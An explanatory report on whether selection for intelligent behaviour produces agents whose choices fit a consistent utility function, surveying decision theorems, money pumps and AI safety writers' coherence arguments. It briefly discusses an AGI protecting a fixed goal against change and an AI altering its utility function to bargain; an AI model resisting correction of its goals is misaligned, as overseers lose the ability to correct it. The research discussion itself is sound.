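# Does selection for intelligent behaviour produce agents that evaluate world states consistently, as a utility function would?

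## The question and the terms it uses

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Many agents choose by looking ahead to where each action leads. For example, Anna and Ben live in the same house, and every morning each of them drives to the beach, the forest or the town. They know the three roads equally well. Anna always ranks the beach above the forest and the forest above the town. Ben's ranking changes with his mood. He puts the forest first on Monday and the town first on Tuesday, and on some days his ranking changes while he is driving, so he turns round and wastes fuel.

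From cases like these, some writers on AI safety infer that evolution, neural network training and market competition, which all favour what performs well, push capable agents toward ranking the possible states of the world in one fixed order and acting on that ranking. This report asks whether selection for intelligent behaviour does produce agents that evaluate world states consistently, as a utility function would. The answer matters for predicting what advanced AI systems will do. The mathematician Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. If capable agents tend to have stable goals, it makes sense to ask which goals a given system has; otherwise, that question may have no answer.

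Ben's changing ranking makes him lose out only when it changes partway through a drive. On days when his mood lasts until evening, he drives as efficiently as Anna, and perhaps the forest is worth more to him when he is gloomy. An observer could then include his mood in the description of the outcome ("the forest on a gloomy day") and recover a fixed ranking. However, adding enough details of this kind would allow a utility function to fit any behaviour.

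### States, policies and utilities

A world state is how the world is at one time, regardless of how it got that way. For example, Anna's car is in the beach car park at noon with half a tank of fuel. A history is the whole sequence of states and actions up to some time, such as Anna leaving at ten, taking the coast road, waiting at a level crossing and parking. Two histories can end in the same state. An agent that evaluates only world states is indifferent between the coast road and the hill road if both get the car to the same place at the same hour with the same fuel. An agent that also enjoys sea views on the way prefers the coast road. Levine builds histories out of observations instead of states because an agent seldom sees the whole state. Anna, for instance, sees the road in front of her but not the closed bridge behind the hill.

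A policy is the rule that determines which action an agent takes in each situation, such as "take the coast road unless it is raining". A world model is whatever inside the agent predicts how states follow from actions, and it can be wrong. Levine imagines a pizza drone whose map marks a highway as the delivery address. The drone's goal is harmless, but the map error leads it to set the pizza down in traffic.

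A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For Anna the numbers might be 1 for the beach, 0.75 for the forest and 0 for the town. As long as every road leads where it should, only the order counts, and 3, 2 and 1 would do just as well. The sizes begin to matter when outcomes are uncertain. Say the bridge on the coast road is shut on 30% of days, and that Anna then ends up in the town. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

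EU = p₁ × u(outcome 1) + p₂ × u(outcome 2) + …

The coast road has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The forest road has a certain utility of 0.75. An expected utility maximiser is an agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, so it takes the forest road. It switches back to the coast road once the bridge is shut on fewer than a quarter of days.

An agent is goal-directed if it reliably brings about certain outcomes from many starting points and despite obstacles. Someone who reaches the beach from any street in the district, even if a bridge is closed, is goal-directed about the beach. This condition is weaker than having a utility function over all world states, since the same person may have no settled preferences about forests and towns.

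Selection is any process that keeps or strengthens what performs well. Evolution keeps the animals that leave more offspring. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps that reduce its error. A haulage firm also selects when it renews the contracts of its fastest drivers. It judges them by their delivery times, without observing how they think.

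### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Anna's 0.75 for the forest looks arbitrary. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s where such a number can come from. Their theorem starts from preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, and the coast road with its unreliable bridge is one. They asked the preferences to meet four axioms:

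- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It never finds two options beyond comparison.
- Transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, so preferences never run in a circle.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was. If Anna prefers the beach to the forest, she also prefers "heads the beach, tails the town" to "heads the forest, tails the town".

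The theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Preferences that satisfy the axioms are called coherent.

The proof constructs the utility function by assigning 0 to Anna's worst outcome, the town, and 1 to her best, the beach. Anna then chooses between the forest for certain and a gamble between the beach and the town, with the odds varied until she is indifferent. Continuity guarantees that such odds exist. If she is indifferent when the gamble gives her the beach with probability 3/4, the forest's utility is 3/4. By independence, every outcome in any lottery can be replaced by its matching beach-or-town gamble. Assuming that Anna treats a gamble over gambles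 as the equivalent single gamble, each lottery then reduces to one overall chance of the beach. That chance equals the lottery's expected utility, and Anna prefers the lottery where it is higher.

Only the zero point and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary. The numbers 0, 3/4 and 1 represent the same preferences as 1, 4 and 5, so it makes no sense to ask how much utility Anna has in total, or whether she has more than Ben.

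Every one of the axioms can be disputed. Many people feel that no chance of death, however small, would be worth ten dollars, which would violate continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good reply, which is that the same people cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death. Some philosophers argue against transitivity because different features may stand out in different comparisons. A buyer might compare cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and C and A by beauty, and end up preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. John Broome answers that the desirability of a fully described car doesn't depend on what it is compared with. If the comparison itself matters to the buyer, it belongs in the description.

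The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, which is more reasonable for a casino game than for deciding whether to take a road with a possibly unsafe bridge. Leonard Savage removed this restriction in 1954. He derived a probability function and a utility function together from a richer set of axioms, so that an agent's preferences determine both how likely it considers events to be and how much it wants their results.

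### Acting as if

Both theorems conclude that the agent behaves as if it were maximising an expected utility, but neither describes how it arrives at its choices. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an explanatory essay from a website on mathematics and AI safety, illustrates the difference with a hospital administrator called Robert, who wants only to save as many lives as possible. He has a fixed budget and a long list of ways to spend it, from a liver transplant for one child to hygiene training for nurses. If he succeeds, and the items on the list are small enough, his spending fits some constant price per life, because otherwise he could have saved more people by moving money from one item to another. Suppose he accepts everything that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects everything above $600,000, and finds nothing on the list in between. Prices of $510,000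 and $590,000 both fit his decisions, but he may have neither figure in mind. He may think it indecent to price a life at all, and just move money around until he can't see how to save anyone else.

A second example comes from neuroscience, where some theorists model an agent as a predictor. Its goal is a probability distribution over the observations it would like to receive, and it acts to keep surprising observations rare. A creature whose goal distribution is concentrated around a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat. Levine shows that minimising this kind of surprise is mathematically the same as maximising expected utility, with the logarithms of the goal probabilities as the utilities. In the full theory, the agent also values information for its own sake, whereas an ordinary maximiser values it only as a means. Both accounts predict that the creature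 puts on a coat, but they describe quite different mechanisms.

Behaviourists in economics hold that utilities merely redescribe what people choose, while mentalists hold that utilities are real psychological states that explain those choices (Okasha 2015, *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*). Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend mentalism for any science that tries to explain behaviour. Their main opponents are the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who treat two theories with the same implications about choice as one theory. Dietrich and List reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. By contrast, Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even a theorist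 who wants to explain choices by beliefs and desires should read the preferences in decision models as facts about choice.

The dispute matters for the completeness axiom. If a preference is just a choice, completeness holds automatically whenever the agent has to choose something. If a preference is a judgement about which option is better, completeness is a substantive assumption and a doubtful one. It is not obvious that a sensible person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for a preference inferred from choices, with no claim about the agent's internal processes. The notion is sound as long as nobody later treats it as a finding about those processes.

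### Three senses of behaviour modelling

Arguments about intelligent agents often rely on the agents' ability to model behaviour. Modelling behaviour can mean any of three activities, and some are better grounds than others for expecting a utility function.

An agent can predict the results of its own actions, as Anna does when she works out that the coast road ends at the beach. In Levine's notation this is a transition rule, T(z′ | z, a), the probability the agent assigns to the next state z′ if it takes action a in state z. An agent that can predict where three roads go still needs a way to choose one, and evaluating the predicted states could provide it.

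An agent can predict other agents without evaluating outcomes. The clearest examples of prediction come from open-source game theory, in which programs read each other's code before they play. They usually play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Some programs simulate the opponent and respond to the result. FairBot, one of the programs that Levine describes, instead searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if and only if there is one. Two copies of FairBot cooperate, and no opponent can exploit it, yet its rule has no step that scores an outcome.

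Finally, developers can train a system to reproduce behaviour, which is how language models begin. A base language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of human writing. Training lowers its average surprise, where the surprise at each token in the text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Its score depends on how well it predicts the text, whatever the text is, and not on bringing about any state of the world. If Ben keeps a diary, a model that follows his moods will predict it better than one that gives him Anna's fixed ranking. Chat assistants are a less simple case, because they are trained further to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences.

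### Three claims that often run together

People who say that capable agents "have utility functions" may mean any of three things. They may mean that some utility function describes the agent's behaviour. They may mean that the agent contains an evaluator, a part that assigns a value to an actual or predicted state, and that this value guides the agent's choice. Or they may mean that selection makes such behaviour, or such a part, more likely.

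A utility function can describe an agent's behaviour even when nothing in the agent evaluates outcomes. Suppose Anna has stopped thinking about destinations and follows a card that her sister wrote, which names a road for every condition of the bridge. Her driving still fits her utility function, although nothing in her compares the beach with the forest. Containing an evaluator doesn't guarantee such a description either. Ben gives each place a mark out of ten every morning and drives to the one with the highest mark, but his marks change from day to day, so no utility function over the three places alone describes where he goes.

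Selection might favour agents whose behaviour a utility function describes, or agents that contain an evaluator. Levine's version of the argument is only about description. An agent with circular preferences will pay to trade its way round the circle and end up poorer (a money pump), so competition may in time favour agents that are "well modeled as maximizing an objective", including agents that nobody designed that way. The survivors need not contain an evaluator, because a trader following good enough written instructions would also avoid these losses.

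Evidence for one of these claims can therefore leave the others unsettled. Decision theorems give conditions under which a utility function describes an agent's preferences, and experiments on animals and people test how well such a description fits their choices. To find an evaluator, researchers need to record from a brain, measure the activity of a trained network, or prove that no agent could perform so well without one. Finding a perfectly consistent animal or an evaluator inside a network still wouldn't show that selection favours either. To show that, researchers need a comparison, such as one between the same network early and late in its training, or between consistent and inconsistent agents that compete in a population until one kind dies out.

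## The argument that better planning favours consistent evaluation

The claim that selection makes consistent evaluation more likely rests on an informal argument. Several writers have defended parts of it, mostly in essays and online discussions, and the parts fit together like this:

1. Harder and more varied tasks reward agents that predict the outcomes of their actions.
2. Predictions help an agent only if it ranks the predicted outcomes.
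3. An agent whose rankings conflict with each other wastes effort.
4. Selection removes waste that is cheap to remove.
5. Therefore, capable systems come to rank outcomes consistently.

The premises describe tendencies, so the conclusion can be no more than a tendency, and it could be too weak to matter.

### From reflexes to plans

In *The Road to Wanting*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI safety researchers Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky explain why harder tasks would favour prediction. They start with a thermostat that turns on the heating below 70°F and the air conditioning above 74°F. A strip of two metals that bends as it warms can work the switches. Soares and Yudkowsky call this behaviour "wantlike" because it steers the house toward one range of temperatures in many kinds of weather. But the thermostat makes no predictions, so if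 its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it runs the heater for ever.

A digger wasp can be a little more flexible. She drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it outside while she inspects the burrow, and then comes out to fetch it. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported that he moved the cricket a few inches during forty inspections in a row, and that each time the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. A wasp from another colony of the same species skipped the inspection after two or three repetitions, as if she had learned that the routine would fail again.

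A full planner can handle new tasks in the way that a driver who has learned the street map can work out a route between any two points. A driver who has only memorised "sharp left at the gas station" for one journey is lost on the next. In a town with 20 destinations, a single map covers all 380 possible journeys from one to another. Soares and Yudkowsky describe the map user's mind as a world model, a search through possible plans, and an evaluator of outcomes. They think natural selection repeatedly produced this arrangement because animals survive better with strategies that work against more obstacles. Even small steps toward it must have been useful, because brains use a lot of energy. If planning had been useless below the human level, mice would have kept brains the size of a spider's.

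This history of planning is plausible, but it offers little evidence. Soares and Yudkowsky admit that the cleverer wasps may only have had slightly less rigid reflexes. Their account also explains why an animal would evaluate outcomes, but not why it would evaluate them the same way from one day to the next.

### What a ranking saves

To choose between predicted outcomes, an agent could store a separate choice for every set of options it might meet, but there are a great many sets. With 50 possible outcomes, the number of different menus of ten options is

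50! / (10! × 40!) = 10,272,278,170.

An agent that stores a value for each of the 50 outcomes needs only 50 numbers. To choose from a menu of ten outcomes, it looks up their values and takes the outcome with the highest. A new outcome adds one number to its list, but would add 2,505,433,700 ten-option menus to the table of separate choices. Robson (2001) makes the same comparison for pairs in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*. If each stored value uses c units of resources and each rule for a pair uses d, then N outcomes require cN units with values and dN(N − 1)/2 with rules. For 50 outcomes, the agent needs 50 values or 1,225 rules. An agent that stores values also has to compare two of them whenever it chooses from a pair, but the number of rules grows much faster than the number of values. Its choices are also consistent, because an agent that ranks outcomes by fixed numbers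 can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

However, no agent faces ten billion menus. Someone who chose from ten options ten times a day for eighty years would face at most 292,000 of them, or about one in 35,000. An animal that faces the same three choices every day needs three rules, and a rule such as "take the nearest one" needs no stored values.

When outcomes are certain, only the order of the 50 numbers matters. The saving is even larger if the agent also faces gambles, because 50 numbers of the right sizes determine every choice between gambles over those outcomes.

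The biggest problem for the argument is that an agent can store several rankings almost as economically as one. An agent with a separate ranking for each of 100 moods or situations stores 5,000 numbers, still far fewer than ten billion. Ben, who gives each destination a new mark every morning, is about as economical as Anna. Economy is therefore a reason to store values, but hardly a reason to use the same values in every situation.

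Biological accounts reach a similar conclusion. Robson and Robalino (2025) argue in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* that evolution cannot build in the location of this year's food, so individuals may do best if they inherit a utility function and choose for themselves where to look. In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) asks when the benefits of having preferences would outweigh the drawbacks. By preferences, he means internal states that represent the expected value of an action or outcome. They help most when the environment varies in ways that matter to the animal and its possible actions differ widely in their benefits and drawbacks. For instance, a thirsty animal that sees both a water hole and a predator has to weigh its need for water against the danger.

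Some behaviour can be controlled by less demanding mechanisms than preferences. Sea slugs eat almost anything, but while laying eggs they release a hormone that suppresses feeding, which keeps them from eating the eggs without their having to assign the eggs a low value. Fixed priorities like this one rule out trade-offs, though. If any gain in safety outranks any amount of food, an animal will abandon a large meal to avoid a trivial risk. Many animals arguably also switch between modes, such as foraging and defending territory, and may have detailed preferences within each. Spurrett would expect one comprehensive and consistent set of values if efficiency were all that mattered, but he notes that no organism has one, and he looks for the reasons in the demands of producing and processing such values. He claims only that preferences can make choice efficient. Shizgal and Conover, who gave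 rats a choice between sugar solution and electrical stimulation of the brain, went further and wrote that orderly choice requires a single common scale.

### How inconsistency wastes effort

Yudkowsky's version of the argument, in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* on Arbital, opens with a money pump. A traveller prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. At $50 a taxi ride, each trip around the circle costs her $150.

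Inconsistency about gambles can cost money too. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. No utility function over amounts of money fits both choices. If receiving nothing has utility 0, taking the certain million implies

u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m),

and dividing both sides by ten gives

0.1 × u($1m) > 0.09 × u($5m),

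which means that the 10% chance of $1 million should be the better gamble. This pattern is a version of the Allais paradox. Yudkowsky turns it into a loss with a switch that selects one of the two long-shot gambles, and two ten-sided dice that settle the result. The player can win only if the first die shows a 9. Before the roll, he pays a penny to move the switch from the $1 million gamble to the $5 million one. If the 9 comes up, he now faces a certain million against a 90% chance of five million, so he pays another penny to move the switch back.

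Inconsistent agents can waste effort even when nobody is taking their money. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) gives the example of a company that cycles through three chief executives with different opinions about everything. One week it tries to expand into textiles, and the next it cuts everything outside its core business.

### Yudkowsky's argument from optimisation

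Yudkowsky's argument depends on these losses being easy to see. He expects that any process strong and general enough to produce a highly capable agent will remove behaviour that is plainly worse than an easily available alternative. Programmers who see their system paying for circular taxi rides will fix it. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, will favour a policy without those rides, and evolution will favour animals that avoid similar waste. The agent may also notice the missing $150. None of these corrections requires knowledge of decision theory, because each loss is reason enough to change the behaviour that caused it.

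Yudkowsky thinks perfect coherence would take too much computation even for advanced agents. Suppose someone asks an agent how likely a mathematical statement A is, and then how likely it is that A and another statement B are both true. If B is a useful step in proving A, thinking about B may lead the agent to see the proof and give the pair a higher probability than it gave A, even though A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. Yudkowsky still expects that people won't be able to predict any large violation of coherence. If a violation is simple enough for a person to foresee, the agent has enough computation to find and remove it, and if it is large enough for a person to care about, it does the agent enough harm to be worth removing.

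He lists several ways this could fail. An inconsistency that never makes the agent worse off could survive, because removing it isn't worth even a little computation. A training process might produce great ability while overlooking one particular kind of inconsistency, though the agent would then have to tolerate it too. Some unusual designs may escape the pressure toward consistency, and there may be a better way of making decisions that nobody has discovered. Developers could also run known algorithms on enormous computing power and prevent the resulting system from modifying itself or building other agents. Arbital therefore advises developers not to rely on coherence in a safety plan without further safeguards.

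The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent may still contradict itself in ways that nobody can predict. Yudkowsky acknowledges that treating such an agent as coherent is a further step. He knows of no relevant case where that step fails, but this is only weak evidence for it.

Much also depends on how much computation and time consistency takes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that exact expected utility maximisation is computationally intractable, so advanced systems may have no incentive to satisfy the axioms. A reader's comment on *Agency and Coherence*, an online essay about selection among simple replicators, gives a numerical example of the trade-off. One agent is always consistent and takes 1 unit of time per step. Its rival takes 0.99 units but is inconsistent on 1% of steps. If a single inconsistent step loses the race, the rival wins only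 when it makes none, which has probability 0.99ⁿ over n steps. That probability is above one half for up to 68 steps, so on these assumptions the consistent agent wins most races only when the task is longer than that.

### Grace's three routes

Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, describes three ways the threat of waste could change an agent. The agent can reform itself, its makers or its training can reform it, or more consistent rivals can outcompete it.

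Grace illustrates self-reform with a software assistant that chooses a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its user now pays $6 instead of $5 and can't attend the classes. If the assistant prefers its user to have more money, it has a reason to change how it weighs offers. Grace expects the repaired preferences to stay close to the old ones. An agent that sometimes trades a red ball for ten blue ones and sometimes for fifteen will probably settle on something like twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, points out that any behaviour fits some utility function. Grace replies that the pressure towards consistency acts on the preferences an agent really has.

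AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which Grace also wrote, gives four conditions for self-reform. The agent has to be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it lies in a relationship between all of its preferences. The likely loss has to be large enough to deserve attention. The agent also has to be able to alter its preferences, and it has to take the loss as a reason to become more consistent.

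Grace doubts that an inconsistent agent must see its losses as a reason to become more consistent. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It can swap $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, and it won't consider itself worse off after either swap. An observer would say that it has lost a dollar, but the agent could just as well conclude that $1 is worth as much as $2. If it is indifferent between such different amounts, it has no clear reason to prefer becoming more consistent to becoming less so. This problem doesn't arise for Yudkowsky's traveller, because Yudkowsky assumes that she consistently prefers more money to less, however confused she is about cities. Self-reform therefore seems most likely in an agent that is already consistent about most things. Grace guesses that inconsistent creatures often do want to reform, though she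 doesn't claim that their preferences give them a good reason to.

Developers and training algorithms don't have this difficulty, because they can judge the agent by money spent or points scored. But they push it toward whatever they reward, which may not be consistency. Grace imagines an AI that values red balls more on Tuesdays. The AI has no conflict to resolve, because it treats a red ball on Tuesday as a different good. But an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball still has a reason to change the AI if it buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The owner wants the AI to share his preferences, so his changes favour consistency only if those preferences are consistent.

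According to *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), some developers increasingly train language models directly for coherence, for example by rewarding a model for admitting uncertainty instead of guessing, or by training it to keep a stable character. If such a model is consistent, its consistency may have little to do with planning.

Competition between agents could add to the pressure for consistency. *Agency and Coherence* describes a population of replicators with random reflexes. Some turn situation A into B, B into C, and C back into A, and so get nowhere. Others never double back, so they reach useful situations more often and leave more copies. Once consistent replicators are common, they can seek out inconsistent ones and take their resources, whereas in a lifeless environment, situations that exploit inconsistency arise only by chance. Most neural networks train without competitors,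 so they face the weaker pressure. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, also points out that an inconsistent agent can easily protect itself from exploitation by no longer trading with anyone it keeps losing to.

The combined strength of these pressures is unknown. Grace notes that people still show the Allais pattern after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure on them can't have been very strong. She is cautious about extending this to AI, because computers have quickly acquired abilities that took humans that long to develop. Evolution may even have favoured some apparent inconsistency in people, because hypocrisy can benefit a social animal. AI Impacts concludes that there is some pressure toward coherence, but that it may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

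### Learned values and changing goals

Millidge argues that nobody could write a planner's ranking of world states by hand for a complex goal, and gives the example of an AI that maximises the number of paperclips. If its utility function counts the paperclips it observes, the AI does best by staring at paperclips, and its score falls whenever it looks away to make more. If the function counts paperclips in the AI's internal picture of the world, the programmers need to know in advance how a system far more capable than they are will represent a paperclip, and the function breaks whenever that representation changes. Chess and Go are easier because their rules define a win. Millidge concludes that for most other goals, a planner will have to learn its utility function from examples, much as it learns everything else.

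A learned utility function contains errors, and planning can increase their effect. A system that searches thousands of plans for the highest predicted utility tends to choose plans whose utility it overestimates. The resulting behaviour may look bizarre but can still be coherent, because a system can act consistently on a mistaken utility function. However, the function may keep changing for as long as the system learns.

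In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asks why we should expect the goals of an AGI (an AI with general abilities like a person's) ever to stop changing. Much writing on AI safety assumes that such a system has one final goal, that this goal directs all of its skills, and that nothing it learns can alter the goal. Consistency doesn't require any of this, since an agent could follow one consistent ranking this year and another next year. Humans became far more capable than other apes without fixed goals, and they often welcome changes in what they care about. One standard argument is that an agent with a fixed goal will protect it, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that turned him into a murderer. But nostalgebraist points out that this doesn't explain how an agent comes to have a fixed goal.

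One reply to *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* is that agents with stable goals steer the world more effectively. For example, if Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon, and the werewolf switches off something that human Alice switched on, both have wasted their effort. If human Alice becomes capable enough, she will want to cure the werewolf or chain her up. Or the two could agree to become a single agent that pursues a compromise between their goals.

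The werewolf story gives a reason for goals to become stable, but only where old and new goals conflict over the same thing. Ben loses nothing if his mood changes between journeys. Goals are more likely to change partway through a longer plan, so this pressure should be strongest on agents with long projects.

Another reply supports nostalgebraist's position. On this view, learning systems have many values, which depend on the situation and change as the system meets new situations. For example, someone whose everyday rules don't settle which charity to support may adopt a new moral principle and then adjust it to fit the values she already has. Competition might also favour changing goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that if others could partly observe an AI's utility function, the AI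 might have reason to change it in order to bargain, make promises and resist blackmail.

### Which evidence tests which premise

No single kind of evidence covers the whole argument.

| Evidence | What it can test |
|---|---|
| Decision theorems | Whether avoiding sure losses requires a utility function (premise 3) |
| Proofs about capable agents | Whether doing well on varied tasks requires a world model or an evaluator (premises 1 and 2) |
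| Evolutionary models | Whether selection favours stored values, and when it removes inconsistency (premises 2 and 4) |
| Choice experiments on animals and people | How much inconsistency remains after long selection (premise 4 and the conclusion) |
| Studies of trained networks | Whether training produces an evaluator, and whether it removes inconsistency (premises 2 and 4) |
| Studies of language models | Whether more capable systems are more consistent (the conclusion) |

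*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that larger language models have fewer circular preferences, while *Incoherent Values?* (2026) reports that current models are less coherent than earlier work claimed. Both results bear on whether capable systems rank outcomes consistently, but they cannot show that planning and the removal of waste produce any consistency, because a language model may also become consistent by imitating people or because its developers trained it to be.

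## Whether avoiding sure losses requires a utility function

According to the third premise of the argument from selection, an agent whose rankings conflict with each other wastes effort. Some philosophers and writers on AI safety make the much stronger claim that any agent that violates an axiom of expected utility theory will, in some situation, follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that leaves it worse off by its own preferences than another available strategy, whatever happens. If that were true of all four axioms, only an agent whose choices fit a utility function could be sure of avoiding dominated strategies. The claim is well supported for circular preferences, but for the other axioms it depends on assumptions that a capable agent might not satisfy.

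### The taxi rides

In the taxi example, which Arbital adapts from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, Yudkowsky's traveller rides from Berkeley to San Francisco, then to San Jose, then back to Berkeley, paying $50 for each ride. She loses the full $150 only if she considers each ride separately. If she knows that the driver will offer exactly these three rides, she can reason backwards from the last one. In San Jose, she would pay to go on to Berkeley, so accepting the second ride means ending up in Berkeley. She prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, so she will refuse the second ride. She therefore takes only the first ride, paying $50 to be in a city she prefers, which is not a loss.

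Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a series of offers that works even against an agent with foresight. In the taxi version, the traveller is in Berkeley, and the driver makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

1. She can pay $50 to stay in Berkeley.
2. She can have a free ride to San Jose.
3. She can have a free ride to San Francisco.

She would choose San Francisco over Berkeley at the third offer, so the second offer is really a choice between San Jose and San Francisco, and she would take San Jose. That makes the first offer a choice between San Jose and Berkeley with $50 less, and she pays the $50. She knew every offer in advance, yet she paid to be in Berkeley when she could have stayed there for free by refusing all three.

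She might object that staying in Berkeley after three refusals is a different outcome from simply staying in Berkeley. Gustafsson replies that distinctions this fine could be used to justify any sequence of choices. He treats two outcomes as different only if a rational agent may care about the difference.

This is a good argument against preferences that run in a circle, but transitivity requires a little more than avoiding circles. Suppose the traveller prefers Berkeley to San Jose and San Jose to San Francisco, but has no preference between Berkeley and San Francisco. Her preferences violate transitivity, but they contain no circle for the driver to exploit.

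### The Allais switch

The Allais pattern violates the independence axiom, and a second version of the switch on Arbital shows how. Here the two long-shot gambles are a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million. Each amounts to a coin flip that gives the player nothing on heads and one of the original gambles on tails, either a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million. By independence, the coin shouldn't affect which gamble he prefers.

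As in the dice version, he pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble before the flip, and another penny to move it back after the coin lands tails.

A player with foresight wouldn't pay the first penny, because he would know that he was going to move the switch back. But he can lose money in another way. Suppose the switch already points to the $5 million gamble, and somebody offers to glue it there for $100. He now much prefers the $5 million gamble, but he knows that without the glue he will pay to move the switch if the coin lands tails. So he pays $100 for a gamble he could have had for free by leaving the switch alone.

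In both cases, the player loses because he changes his mind after the coin lands tails. He updates on the result and then chooses as if heads had never been possible. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI safety, argues that a reflectively stable agent, one that doesn't want to change how it makes decisions, wouldn't do this.

His reason comes from a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor flips a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $50. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $50 after tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying gains the agent nothing, so an agent that updates will refuse. But before the flip, being the kind of agent that pays is worth

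0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $50 = $499,975

on average. An agent that can rewrite itself before the flip will therefore turn itself into one that pays. It will choose a policy for both results of the coin and keep to it.

An agent like this can have the Allais preferences without taking a sure loss. It compares three policies at the start: leave the switch alone, move it once, or move it and move it back. It prefers moving the switch once, so it pays one penny and refuses to pay another. It has to rank lotteries to choose between policies, but the ranking doesn't have to satisfy independence. Garrabrant concludes that rational agents don't need a utility function, although they may have one.

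Gustafsson rejects this way of avoiding the loss. He assumes that only the options still ahead of an agent should affect its choice, and he argues that sticking to an earlier plan creates problems of its own. But his argument is about what rationality requires, and an agent that sticks to its plans avoids the loss even if doing so is irrational. For AI, it matters more whether training would produce such an agent. Garrabrant doubts that the first dangerous systems will stick to their plans, but he thinks that systems that understand and can easily modify themselves might soon come to do so. Such systems are also supposed to be the most coherent.

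### What the theorems leave out

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley made a broader objection after reviewing the "coherence theorems" that writers on AI safety often cite. He found none that proves their claim that an agent must either behave like an expected utility maximiser or risk following a dominated strategy.

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect a list of axioms with a utility function, but they don't involve losses. Dutch book theorems show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. For example, if Ben thinks that a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails, he will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads and 70 cents for one worth $1 on tails, spending $1.30 to win $1. But these theorems only restrict his beliefs, and he could correct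 those without having consistent preferences.

The remaining argument is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Arbital recommends as the real case for expected utility. Under the theorem, a policy that chooses an action for each observation is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that they have to be.

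Rohin Shah replied to Thornley with a theorem about an agent that can name the price it would pay to move from any possible world to any other. If nobody can money-pump this agent, and it would pay to move from one world to a second and from the second to a third, then it wouldn't move from the third back to the first unless somebody paid it. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it only rules out cyclic preferences. The theorem also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every pair of worlds.

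Shah thought that Thornley's standard for what counts as a "coherence theorem" was too strict, since every theorem has assumptions and any plain-English summary leaves some of them out. By the end of their exchange, the two agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether anyone had made a serious mistake. Shah thought the more important gap was that no such theorem shows that an AI will have goals at all.

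### Incomplete preferences

If the theorems assume completeness, defending it requires a separate argument. Suppose Anna has booked a week by the sea with breakfast (A+), which she prefers to the same week without breakfast (A). She could also spend the week with her sister (B), and she has no preference between B and either seaside week.

Anna has a preferential gap between A and B, meaning that she prefers neither and a small improvement to one doesn't change that. If she were indifferent, adding breakfast to the seaside week would be enough to make her prefer it to visiting her sister. The completeness axiom rules out preferential gaps. Having to choose doesn't show that Anna's preferences are complete, because she can choose arbitrarily and still have a gap.

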